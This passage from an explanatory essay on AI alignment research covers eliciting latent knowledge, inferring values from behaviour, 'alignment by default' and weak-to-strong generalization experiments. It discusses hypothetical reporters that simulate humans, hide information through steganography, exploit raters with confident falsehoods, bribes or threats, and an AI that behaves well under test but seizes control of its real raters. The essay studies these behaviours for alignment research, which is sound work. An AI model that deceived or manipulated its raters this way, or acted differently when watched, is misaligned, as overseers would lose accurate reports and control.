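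**Working with many predictors.** A translator is specific to one predictor, and its output becomes meaningless if someone rearranges that predictor's variables. A simulator works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way, so developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for one particular predictor and producing meaningless output with any other. It would have to store a description of that predictor, which would make it more complex, but perhaps not by much, because even a physics simulation with a vast number of variables can follow a few laws.

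People could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across cases. If two cases involve nearly the same actions and footage but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. To avoid such patterns, a simulator would have to account for every other case that people might compare with this one, and answering honestly might take less computation.

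The counterexample is a reporter that predicts which answers will look consistent. Doing so depends mainly on what people can check, so with a large enough predictor it could again take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, but they consider this argument far from conclusive.

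Most of these counterexamples rely on the same imbalance. The difficulty of simulating people is limited because it depends on people, while the difficulty of translating depends on the predictor and can keep growing. The report's reasoning therefore gives some support to optimism about models whose concepts are close to ours, because a preference for simplicity would then favour the direct translator. It gives much less support to optimism about models whose concepts have moved beyond ours. The report leaves open which kind developers will end up with. When it came out, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

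### What the 2022 prize entries added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose solutions. It received 197 entries and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. An entry won a prize if it overcame every counterexample the Center had already listed, so judging the winners often meant finding a new way for a reporter to cheat.

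Several entries suggested rewarding answers that vary even when the footage is the same, since a translator's answers vary with what is really happening and a simulator's do not. But a simulator can also vary its answers without tracking the truth. Where a person would be unsure, it can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possibilities the person would consider.

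Rewarding useful variation works better. Developers could train a second AI on some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when its answers help. The simplest way to cheat is steganography, or hiding information in an innocent message, for example by using the choice of wording as a code. Entrants dealt with this by allowing only a few fixed answers or by checking that answers agreed with each other. A reporter might still encode information in its answers about things people can't see, such as events on the far side of the moon. Developers could avoid irrelevant questions like that one, but they would still need to ask about other things people can't see, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera.

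Another winning idea was to require that small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. For example, in a series of robberies, a fake screen might go up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it is too fast for the camera to catch. The translator's answer is "stolen" every time, while the simulator's answer changes abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" once the camera can't catch the screen going up.

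To use this as a penalty, developers need to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure, how much the predictor's internal state has changed, can penalize the honest reporter. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, it can reverse a fact by inserting the word "not", and the honest reporter's answer then reverses even though the internal state has barely changed.

Other prizewinners proposed compressing the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. In principle, the best compression would keep only what matters to a person's beliefs, including mistaken ones. The Center wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a compression, and thought that in practice a compression would probably mix honest translation with simulation.

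Entries that tried to detect a simulator by its resemblance to other models of people did less well. A simulator's workings can be scrambled so that nobody can adapt them to another task, and if simulation takes little enough computation, even the scrambled version may need less than translation does.

The contest left the problem unsolved, but a counterexample to the better entries has to assume more than a large predictor. The Center says some of the counterexamples depend on a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world.

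### Reasoning about the rater or like the rater

Christiano drew a related distinction in *Two Kinds of Generalization* (2015). A learner predicting a person's judgements can treat the person as part of the world and reason about what causes their behaviour, or it can reason about the question itself, using a model like the person's own.

A learner that reasons about the rater and one that reasons like the rater usually predict the same ratings. They differ if, for example, someone is going to bribe the rater to give a bad answer a high rating. The first learner takes the bribe into account and predicts the high rating, while the second considers only how good the answer is and predicts a low one.

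A search for the shortest program favours reasoning about the person, because it doesn't limit how long the program runs. A short program could state the laws of physics, simulate the universe from the beginning, and pick out the rater. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, observes that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist mostly of that description, and we will learn nothing from it about the person in particular.

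A search for small circuits favours reasoning like the rater. Each step of a calculation in a circuit needs its own components, so a limit on size restricts the amount of calculation as well as the length of the instructions. Simulating the rater's whole surroundings would take an enormous circuit, while judging answers roughly as the rater does would take a much smaller one. A neural network does a limited amount of calculation in each pass, so in this respect it is more like a circuit than like a program with unlimited time. Models that reason at length before they answer have more room to simulate the rater's surroundings.

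A preference for small circuits helps only partly, at best. A learner that reasons like the rater can lack the same knowledge, and the human simulator in the diamond example also reasons with the person's own Bayes net. The preference might therefore make a model less likely to anticipate bribes or altered records, but still leave it inclined to favour "Yangon, definitely".

### When behaviour can't separate goals from errors

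The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers in some cases, so the right labels could separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, however, study a problem in which the competing explanations predict the same behaviour for everything a person will ever do. The problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from their behaviour.

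They describe a person with two parts. The *reward function* R gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the *policy* π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer can learn at most the policy π, and any reward function fits any policy under some planner. The simplest such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

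Three explanations fit the raters who marked "Yangon, definitely" as good. They may want true answers and go wrong when they don't know the facts. They may want exactly what they approve of and have made no mistake. Or they may want the opposite of what they approve of and always choose wrongly. All three predict the same ratings for every possible answer, so more ratings can't help a learner choose between them.

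Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives the smallest worked example. A simple agent, H, can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an observer can press a third, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. Each time the observer presses X, H switches from the button it has been pressing to the other one. H shuts off after a fixed number of turns, and these rules describe it completely.

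Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the sixth turn. H presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times. At least three accounts of what H wants seem natural.

| What H wants | Result | What X does | How to help H |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press B(0) | 6 out of 10 | forces H to act against its wishes | never press X |
| To press B(1) | 4 out of 10 | frees H to do what it wants | press X at once |
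| To press B(0) after an even number of presses of X, and B(1) after an odd number | 10 out of 10 | changes what H enjoys | X makes no difference |

One could also reverse the third goal and say that H is perfectly bad at getting what it wants. All these accounts fit H's complete program, but they imply conflicting ways to help H.

### Why simplicity doesn't solve it

It is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour gives π in one short extra step, by applying p to R. Therefore

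$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1$$

where c₁ is the length of the instruction for that step. From π, another short program builds the pair (p_π, 0), in which the person values nothing and the planner simply outputs π. If that program has length c₂, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

Both constants are small in any reasonable programming language, so no explanation, including the right one, can be much simpler than the useless one in which the person has no goals. The same is true of the explanation that everything people do is exactly what they want.

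Reversing every goal is just as cheap. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward function before applying p, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The right explanation and its exact opposite differ by two minus signs, so a learner that prefers simpler explanations has almost no basis for choosing between them.

An assistant that picks the wrong goal could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Including running time in the measure of simplicity doesn't help, because the goal-free explanation runs about as fast as the policy.

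Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the right explanation is considerably more complex than the useless ones. Part of their evidence is anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much the person will pay for something. An account of what people want has to classify anchoring, but not paying more for better chocolate, as a mistake. The policy includes both habits but doesn't indicate which is a mistake. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

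This further claim is only a conjecture. The shortest description of human behaviour may itself describe goals and how people fall short of them, much as the shortest description of a chess player's moves would probably mention the rules and the aim of winning. The right explanation would then be hardly longer than the policy. But the useless explanations would still be nearly as short as the policy, and the reversed one would still be as short as the right one. This possibility weakens the case that simplicity favours a wrong explanation, but gives no reason to think that simplicity favours the right one.

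Rohin Shah, who reposted Armstrong's essay in a series on learning human values, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the regularisers used in machine learning. He still considers the proof suggestive evidence that those regularisers would fail too.

### Assumptions that help

To choose between the two rules, a learner has to assume something about people that their behaviour can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They argue that people must rely on such assumptions too, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

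A common choice is noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually pick the better option and err at random. The formula for reward models given earlier makes this assumption, because the chance of choosing an answer rises with its score and there is no term for a consistent mistake. Noisy rationality rules out the reversed explanation, but it also leads the learner to treat every predictable error as a preference, which is how "Yangon, definitely" came out ahead by 0.85.

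Readers of Armstrong's post suggested weaker assumptions. One wrote that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich. If his real goals were the reverse of his apparent ones, he must have wanted to stab himself and failed. He thought one such case was enough to reject that explanation, and that further tests would rule out most of the harmful ones. Armstrong replied that any particular explanation is easy to reject, but that many others simpler than the right one would remain. They eventually agreed that a few obvious assumptions rule out many explanations, but still disagreed about whether those that remained would be safe.

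Another reader proposed looking for self-defeating trades. Suppose someone gives up an A and an E for a B, swaps the B for a C, and swaps the C for an A. They end up where they started, minus the E. If they later trade an A for ten Es, they evidently value Es, so the earlier trades look like a mistake. The reader pointed out that this assumes people get nothing from the trading itself. That assumption is plausible in an ordinary market, but less so at a flea market, where people may trade for fun.

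An observer can also look for evidence inside the agent. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand that loses only if he holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and believe he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. She would call for either reason, but the reasoning behind the call would differ. If the program that produces her choice estimates her chances from the cards, that suggests she wants the money. But the observer has to know which part of the program represents the cards, and a label such as "card estimate" could be wrong. Researchers face the same difficulty when they search a trained model's internal activity for the information it contains.

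The theorem's conclusion depends on what counts as a reasonable language. Simplicity is relative to a language, and one could design a language in which the right account of human goals is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language degenerate, but they acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. A pretrained model may provide something like a language that favours the right account. It has learned from text in which people constantly distinguish what someone wanted from what they did by mistake, and it might need only a few bits to refer to that distinction. But that text is also human behaviour, so the theorem applies to it as well. A learner can benefit from what people write about their goals and errors only if it takes some of it as true, which is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly mild one.

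## Whether a concept learned before the ratings wins

Optimists hope that ratings will only have to pick out a concept that a pretrained model already has. If the model can use "true" much more easily than "what these raters would approve", training might select "true" even when the ratings contain predictable errors.

John Wentworth, who argued the pessimistic side with Tyre and Davis, had earlier written a detailed version of this optimistic argument. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he asks whether AI might come to pursue human values if developers simply made their networks larger and kept whatever worked. He gives this about a 10% chance.

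### Natural abstractions

Wentworth begins with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they say and do, so it would contain everything there is to know about their values. But the values would depend on the molecules in an extremely complicated way, which he calls the *embedding* of the values in the model. Nobody could make those values a system's goal without specifying the embedding. The concept therefore has to be in a form that another part of the system can easily use, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that.

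Trees pose the same problem. A molecular simulation of a forest contains the trees, but no simple part of it stands for "tree". Neural networks trained to predict often have such a part, such as a single neuron that becomes active when a picture contains a tree, or a particular combination of a few neurons. This happens in networks with different designs and training data, so Wentworth looks for the cause in the world rather than in the networks.

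He calls "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that matters far away from it. Someone across a field can notice a tree's height but not the exact position of a molecule inside its trunk, because the jostling of the air in between wipes out the effects of the molecule's position. A network can't track every molecule, so it must rely on summaries, and networks that predict the same world should arrive at similar ones.

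In episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Wentworth divides this idea into three claims: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, people mostly use those abstractions, and the abstractions consist of information that stays relevant at a distance. He has a theorem that supports the last claim for worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. Over a long enough distance, only information that passes along almost perfectly at every step still matters.

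Natural abstractions might also explain how children learn words so quickly. A baby often learns "apple" from one or two examples. By Wentworth's rough count, ruling out every other way to sort large images would take about 2 to the power of a million labelled pictures. The baby must already have a short list of likely concepts, so the word only has to indicate one of them. Ratings could likewise indicate one of the concepts a pretrained model already has.

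The theorem describes which information survives but doesn't yet cover what a learner does with it. Wentworth points out that a system could scramble its inputs and unscramble them at the end without losing any accuracy. If networks still have usable concepts, something else in training must lead to them. He suspects that training tends to produce solutions that still work after small changes to the data or the network.

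Human values are less clearly a natural abstraction, since they look like a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth answers that a tree is also a jumble, and humans probably have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that networks trained to predict will end up with a simple embedding of human values.

He later said that almost everyone who discussed the essay with him had missed the distinction between the things people care about and their values. He was fairly confident that the things, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. The argument is therefore stronger when trainers want true answers about capital cities than when they want good outcomes.

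### The window

The second half of the argument is about training such a model on ratings. Wentworth assumes that any process for collecting data on what people want will partly misrepresent it. In his hopeful case, the data are so noisy that they fit both people's real values and the process that produced the data.

A learner that already has a concept of human values can score well immediately by using it to predict the ratings. If the data are noisy enough, it may never learn that it could score better by modelling the rating process. It would then keep using human values as a proxy for the ratings, even though the trainers chose the ratings to represent human values.

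For this to work, the data must be good enough to indicate the concept but too poor to reveal the rating process. Such a range of data quality is possible because random errors can delay the learning of predictable ones, but Wentworth warns that it may not exist. He expects most training objectives to miss it because they are so far from what people want that a learner could detect the difference from even a little data.

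Developers might still find a suitable objective by trial and error, provided nothing went irreversibly wrong first. Wentworth thinks the most likely failure is that they would end up keeping systems that only appear to do what people want.

If the model has a simple embedding of human values, he gives this second step a 10–20% chance. Multiplying by the 70% for the first step gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. He roughly halves that estimate for the long run, in which AI systems design their successors.

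One reader asked why the model wouldn't contain other concepts that fit the ratings better than human values do. Wentworth agreed that for most simple objectives it probably would. For example, if developers trained a model on what people call ethical on Twitter, a concept related to signalling virtue to others would probably fit better. He thinks natural abstractions are usually far apart, so few would lie close to human values, but he had not yet written up his reasons.

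This objection is more serious than it may seem, because a learner can miss the intended concept without a detailed model of the raters. Any model trained on human writing will have the concept "sounds confident", which fits some ratings better than "true" does.

### Why prior learning reduces the labels needed

In a review of Wentworth's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, restated the argument without assuming anything about neural networks. An AI learns to predict a constant stream of observations but receives only an occasional label. If the rule behind the labels is complicated, learning it from labels alone takes a great many. But if the rule is short to state in terms of what the AI has already learned from its observations, a few labels may be enough.

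A standard result in learning theory gives a sense of the saving. Suppose the labels are all correct, and the learner picks a rule that fits them and takes at most L bits to describe. To get fewer than a share ε of new items wrong, it needs about

$$n \approx \frac{0.7\,L}{\varepsilon}$$

labels. With a target error rate of 1%, a rule that takes a million bits to describe from scratch needs about 70 million labels. If the rule takes only 100 bits to describe in terms of concepts the learner already has, it needs about 7,000.

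Kosoy first read Wentworth as claiming that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and she corrected her review when he explained that he meant the things people value. Her version still holds after the correction because it only requires human values to be shorter to describe using what the AI has learned than using raw observations, and Wentworth agreed with that.

She also thought he was too optimistic. Prior learning can reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero, and the learner must still assume something about how the labels relate to human values. If that assumption is wrong, the learner will make the usual errors.

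A model that has already learned a lot about people can describe raters' habits, as well as the intended concept, in fewer bits. It therefore needs fewer ratings to learn either one, so its earlier learning doesn't favour the intended concept in particular.

### Davis's case for pretraining

Davis, speaking as Simplicia in the comments on his dialogue, argued that language models are unlikely to exploit their raters in drastic ways because of how developers train them. Using a distinction from Christiano, he thought that current models mostly reason like a rater rather than about one. Their abilities come mainly from predicting human text, and RLHF then changes them relatively little.

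Davis asked GPT-4 how a system could get good ratings, and bribing the rater came seventh on its list of eight. He took this to show only that people write about bribery. A model can describe a strategy without trying to carry it out, and he noted that language models don't threaten or bribe the people who rate them.

He also shared the hope that training a model on a reward need not make it pursue reward, and compared this to his own attitude to heroin. Taking heroin would make him more likely to take it again, but he doesn't take it because he doesn't want to become an addict. Similarly, a model that training has made honest in ordinary situations might not seek out situations where dishonesty is rewarded.

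Davis's most concrete point was about a penalty that developers commonly include in the last step of RLHF. It discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and it uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) the answer's score, and β the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, the final probability of each answer is

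$$P(y) \propto P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The starting model therefore still influences the result, but a high enough score can outweigh it. Suppose that before this step a model says "Naypyidaw" 90% of the time and "Yangon, definitely" the other 10%. The raters' choices gave the false answer a lead of 0.85.

| Penalty strength β | Change in the odds of the false answer | Final probability of the false answer |
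|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 times higher | 21% |
| 0.39 | 9 times higher | 50% |
| 0.1 | about 4,900 times higher | 99.8% |

Suppose the starting model would threaten the rater once in 500 million answers, and that a threat would raise the score by 1. With β at 0.1, training makes threats about 22,000 times more likely, but they still occur only about once in 23,000 answers. The penalty can keep threats rare while still letting the model learn to give a confident false answer.

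### Pretraining also teaches how people err

Wentworth, writing as Doomimir, replied that pretraining makes raters easier to exploit. Anyone who has read the internet can predict that a rater will label a picture an apple if it comes with an offer of $100 to do so. Ordinary human mistakes are at least as easy to learn from the same text, which contains many bad arguments that persuaded people. A pretrained model can probably represent "what a non-expert would find convincing" about as easily as "true".

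Wentworth wasn't reassured that models don't threaten raters, because threats don't work well. Raters know that the model can't hurt or pay them. As a Boy Scout, he took part in an exercise in which each person tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. As he remembers it, only two succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and the other was Wentworth, who tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had ended.

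He expected models to exploit raters in ways nobody would notice. They might repeat a falsehood that most people believe, or give detailed citations that raters don't have time to check. They might recommend something that works well for a few years but turns out badly later. A model can learn any of this without moving far from ordinary human writing, so the penalty that makes threats rare would be weak here.

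Another commenter objected that the claim that pretraining makes exploitation easier means little without an estimate of how much easier. Models trained with RLHF mostly do what people ask, and pretraining may also make whatever exploits they do learn milder and closer to common sense. The objection is fair, because an argument about which rules are easy to learn doesn't establish how often a model will follow them. But counting how often users are satisfied wouldn't settle that question, because satisfied users can share the raters' mistakes.

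### Having a concept and being directed by it

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth distinguishes whether the AI's reasoning uses a human-like concept of happiness from whether the AI plans its actions to bring about happiness in that sense. The optimistic argument tends to treat these as one question.

Tyre proposed giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations. Wentworth thought the AI would probably acquire the concept of happiness, and that it could do so without any labels. But he expected the AI's goal to be its own concept of the rating process rather than happiness, because pursuing ratings earns more reward.

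A model that correctly explains what makes people happy has shown only that it has the concept, not that it acts on it. Similarly, a historian can explain a medieval code of honour without living by it, and a fraudster needs a good idea of what is true in order to avoid saying it.

Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth said that it roughly would, because pursuing ratings would no longer earn more reward than pursuing happiness. But the two goals would still earn the same reward, and an AI that had learned to want good ratings could behave very differently after training. Something else, such as a preference for simplicity, would have to determine which goal the AI learned.

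Tyre also suggested that the order of learning might help. Early in training, an AI would not yet clearly understand how its raters work, and "don't hurt people" is a much simpler lesson than "do whatever this process rewards". The simpler lesson might become part of its motivation first. By the time it understood the raters, it might try to keep the values it already had.

He saw that this depends on the AI generalising by the right amount. From examples about stabbing, shooting and freezing people, it has to learn not to violate anyone's body. It may generalise too little and treat stabbing someone with a knife that has a different handle as acceptable, or generalise too much and treat all the examples as being about pleasing the raters.

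Based on this idea, some optimists propose giving a model data about values before it knows how to deceive anyone. But developers usually pretrain a model before collecting ratings, so it already knows a great deal about people when it receives its first rating, and perhaps has only the particular habits of its own raters left to learn.

Good behaviour in tests may not show which goal an AI has acquired. Wentworth imagines an AI that could seize control of its raters inside a simulation. If it pursues ratings and understands the test, it will reason that the real raters would give it a low rating for doing so, and it will leave the simulated raters alone. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to seize control of the real raters. It needs only an accurate idea of where its ratings come from, not a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

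This story assumes an AI that plans by searching for actions that serve some internal goal. Wentworth believes that an AI is general roughly to the extent that it works this way, whereas one that relies on fixed habits could just have good habits. Tyre wasn't sure, because GPT-4 seemed fairly general to him and he guessed that it was closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. If he is right, there is still a difference between having a concept and being directed by it, but there may be no single goal for training to get wrong.

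### What happens to the window as models improve

As models learn more about people, they need fewer bits to describe raters' mistakes, and the window gets smaller. Suppose 2% of ratings contain predictable errors and another 10% are wrong at random. The model has a thousand concepts the ratings might refer to, so choosing one takes about 10 bits. Each rating supplies at most 0.48 bits towards that choice, so the model needs at least 21 ratings to find the intended concept. The more bits it takes to describe the predictable errors, the more ratings the model needs before it benefits from learning them.

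| Bits needed to describe the errors | Ratings before learning them pays |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 10,300 |
| 50 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | about 200 |

The first row uses the earlier estimate of 500 bits for a rule written out in English. A model that already has a concept of what persuades non-experts could refer to it in far fewer bits. There is still a window even at 10 bits, because errors are rare and the learner sees many more examples of the intended concept. But 100,000 ratings would be far beyond the window's upper end in all three cases.

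Like the earlier estimates, these figures show only the direction of the effect. They suggest that developers who rely on the window should use few ratings, stop training early, and rely less on ratings as models improve. Wentworth likewise said that the strategy would fail if training ever found the true optimum of its objective. It could work only while training was weak or the data were too limited to distinguish the objective from human values.

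Recent optimists mostly appeal to how language models have turned out. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) recalls the old fear that a machine would grant our wishes too literally, as the gods did for King Midas. It argues that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what their words meant and what they really wanted, and that now people can. This is good evidence that models have the relevant concepts, but Wentworth already granted that they do.

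Others make the stronger claim that models also act on those concepts. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that the processes that make large models competent also give them strong tendencies to behave as people think they should. The blogger agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, describes AI models as really nice and somewhat naive, and asks why models that have never had thoughts of taking over would suddenly start, given that the idea is already in their training data. That is a reasonable challenge to Wentworth's more lethal scenarios. It is a weaker challenge to concerns about ordinary rating errors, because raters reward niceness and a model that had learned to please them would also be nice.

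*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that pretraining affects what models do as well as what they know. It reports that text about AI in the pretraining data influences how aligned a model turns out to be, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. But pretraining can also leave a model with bad tendencies that later training fails to remove, and the result doesn't show that a model will prefer the truth when raters consistently reward a falsehood.

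A LessWrong post from February 2026 treats jailbreaking, in which users word a request so that a model breaks its own rules, as evidence against alignment by default. Jailbreaking illustrates Wentworth's distinction between having a concept and being reliably directed by it, because a model may be able to explain why a request is harmful but still grant it when someone rewords it.

Davis has since narrowed his claim. In a later exchange with people who share MIRI's concerns, he argued that networks favour simple functions, so a model's training data gives a good idea of what the model will be like. He said present language models seem fairly safe for much the same reason that internet text is safe. One of the others asked why the simplest function that fits the data should also be good for people. Davis replied that he wasn't claiming it would be, and that he expected the approach to stop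 working once AI systems train each other on data that people can't check.

An experiment on this question needs more accurate labels for testing than for training, because otherwise a model that has learned the raters' errors will score well on the test. Wentworth made this point to Davis and said that OpenAI did this properly in its research on weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

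## Stronger models trained on weaker models' labels

The OpenAI research that Wentworth mentioned examined whether a capable model can become more accurate than whoever labelled its training data. In 2023 nobody could test this with people supervising models far more capable than themselves, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small models in place of the people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained large models on labels from much smaller ones and then scored them against correct labels. The large models were usually more accurate than the small ones that labelled their training data. But this effect, known as weak-to-strong generalization, almost vanished when the small models' errors were easy to predict.

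### Small models in place of human raters

Each experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small pretrained model, the *supervisor*, on correct labels for some task. It learns the task imperfectly, and then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. They train a larger pretrained model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of how well the student could have done.

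All the language models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers used three kinds of tasks. The first was 22 standard text-classification datasets, covering ethics, common sense, science and other subjects, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling, on comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

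The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 100%. In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the test pictures right. A classifier built on DINO, a much newer image model, got 74.9% right after training on correct labels and 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels. Its PGR is (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or 42%. A smaller DINO model had a higher PGR, 58%, because it got 60.7% right with AlexNet's labels and only 63.7% with correct ones.

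### What the students recovered

In virtually all the experiments, the student outperformed its supervisor. How much of the gap it recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of using a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size | recovers less |
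| Reward modelling | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | little change |

These results are evidence against the simplest pessimistic view, that a capable learner just reproduces whatever labels it gets. However, the results were weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train their products. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

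The reward-modelling task also provides limited evidence about human error, because its "correct" labels were the human raters' own choices. A student with a PGR of 100% would have predicted those choices as well as a model trained on them directly, including any preference for confident falsehoods. The experiment tests whether a large model can recover human ratings from a small model's imitation of them, not whether it can recover what the raters meant.

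PGR can also exaggerate what a student learned from the labels, because a large pretrained model may already be better at the task than its supervisor. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no extra training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports results for OLMo2, a family of openly available language models, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisor averaged 43.1%. The largest student averaged 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the supervisor's labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Its PGR was therefore 83%, but the same formula gives 81% before it was trained on any labels. The weak labels produced only 12% of the improvement that correct labels did. The supervisors in the OpenAI experiments had been trained on the task, unlike this one, so PGR was probably less exaggerated there.

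### Helping the student to disagree

Burns and colleagues also tried to make students copy less. Their most successful method was a *confidence loss*, which changes the target that training pushes the student towards. Ordinarily the target is the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss it is a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's current answer}$$

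The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a 90% probability that an answer is right, while the student leans towards "wrong", which counts as 0. At the start of training, the target is 0.9. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.23, so training reinforces the student's own answer. The supervisor's labels therefore have the most influence early, when they indicate what the task is, and less once the student has formed its own predictions.

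With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse. Because half the answers in each dataset were right, the method also adjusted the cutoff so that the student marked half of each batch as right. This adjustment made a significant difference in a few cases, but it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

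The confidence loss adds to the learner's inductive bias, as would the penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered for their reporter. The loss helps if the student's initial prediction is more accurate than the label. If pretraining has taught the student the same error that the raters make, the loss would reinforce it.

The methods that helped varied by task. In chess, it helped to use a series of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. The same approach helped only slightly on text and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, extra training to predict the text of the candidate answers, ignoring which ones raters had preferred, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, presumably because the model came to represent the relevant qualities of the answers more strongly.

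Stopping training early also helped. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. It couldn't have been memorising repeated items, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's errors. One would expect the student to learn the intended concept first and the errors later if the concept is easier to learn.

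Stopping training at the best moment gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end on text classification, and about 5 points higher on reward modelling. But the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment, and trainers wouldn't have those for a task that nobody can judge. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels lost about 10 of the 15 points on text classification.

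### Which errors the students copied

Agreement between student and supervisor measures copying more directly. If a supervisor is 70% accurate, a student that answered everything correctly would agree with it on 70% of items. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students must have copied some of their supervisors' errors.

For yes-or-no questions, one can work out how many. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy and e the share of its errors that the student copies. Then

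$$\text{agreement} - \text{student's accuracy} = (1-w)(2e-1)$$

The student agrees with its supervisor more often than it answers correctly if and only if it copies more than half of the supervisor's errors. The confidence loss brought agreement below accuracy in a few of its most successful cases, so those students copied fewer than half of the errors.

Larger students consistently copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. This result surprised the researchers and is the paper's best evidence for the optimistic view. The researchers suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller models, at least from limited data.

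If so, students should copy more errors when the errors are easier to fit. The researchers tested this by comparing different kinds of error at the same overall accuracy. For each question in SciQ, a set of science questions, they extracted a medium-sized language model's internal features. Supervisors were simple classifiers that received only some of these features, while students received all of them. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly by ignoring the extra features.

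| Errors in the labels | How accurate the student became |
|---|---|
| Errors of a supervisor the student can reproduce exactly | hardly better than the supervisor |
| The same number of errors, placed at random | much better than its labels |
| Errors of a reproducible supervisor, plus random flips | close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips |

The last row is the most informative because its labels, like human ratings, contain both random and systematic errors. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

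In another comparison, the researchers started from correct labels and flipped as many as the small model got wrong. Each version flipped labels either at random, on the longest items, on the shortest, or on those where a model trained on correct labels was least or most confident. The PGR varied widely between versions. Students learned the errors on long items much faster than a real small model's errors. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training.

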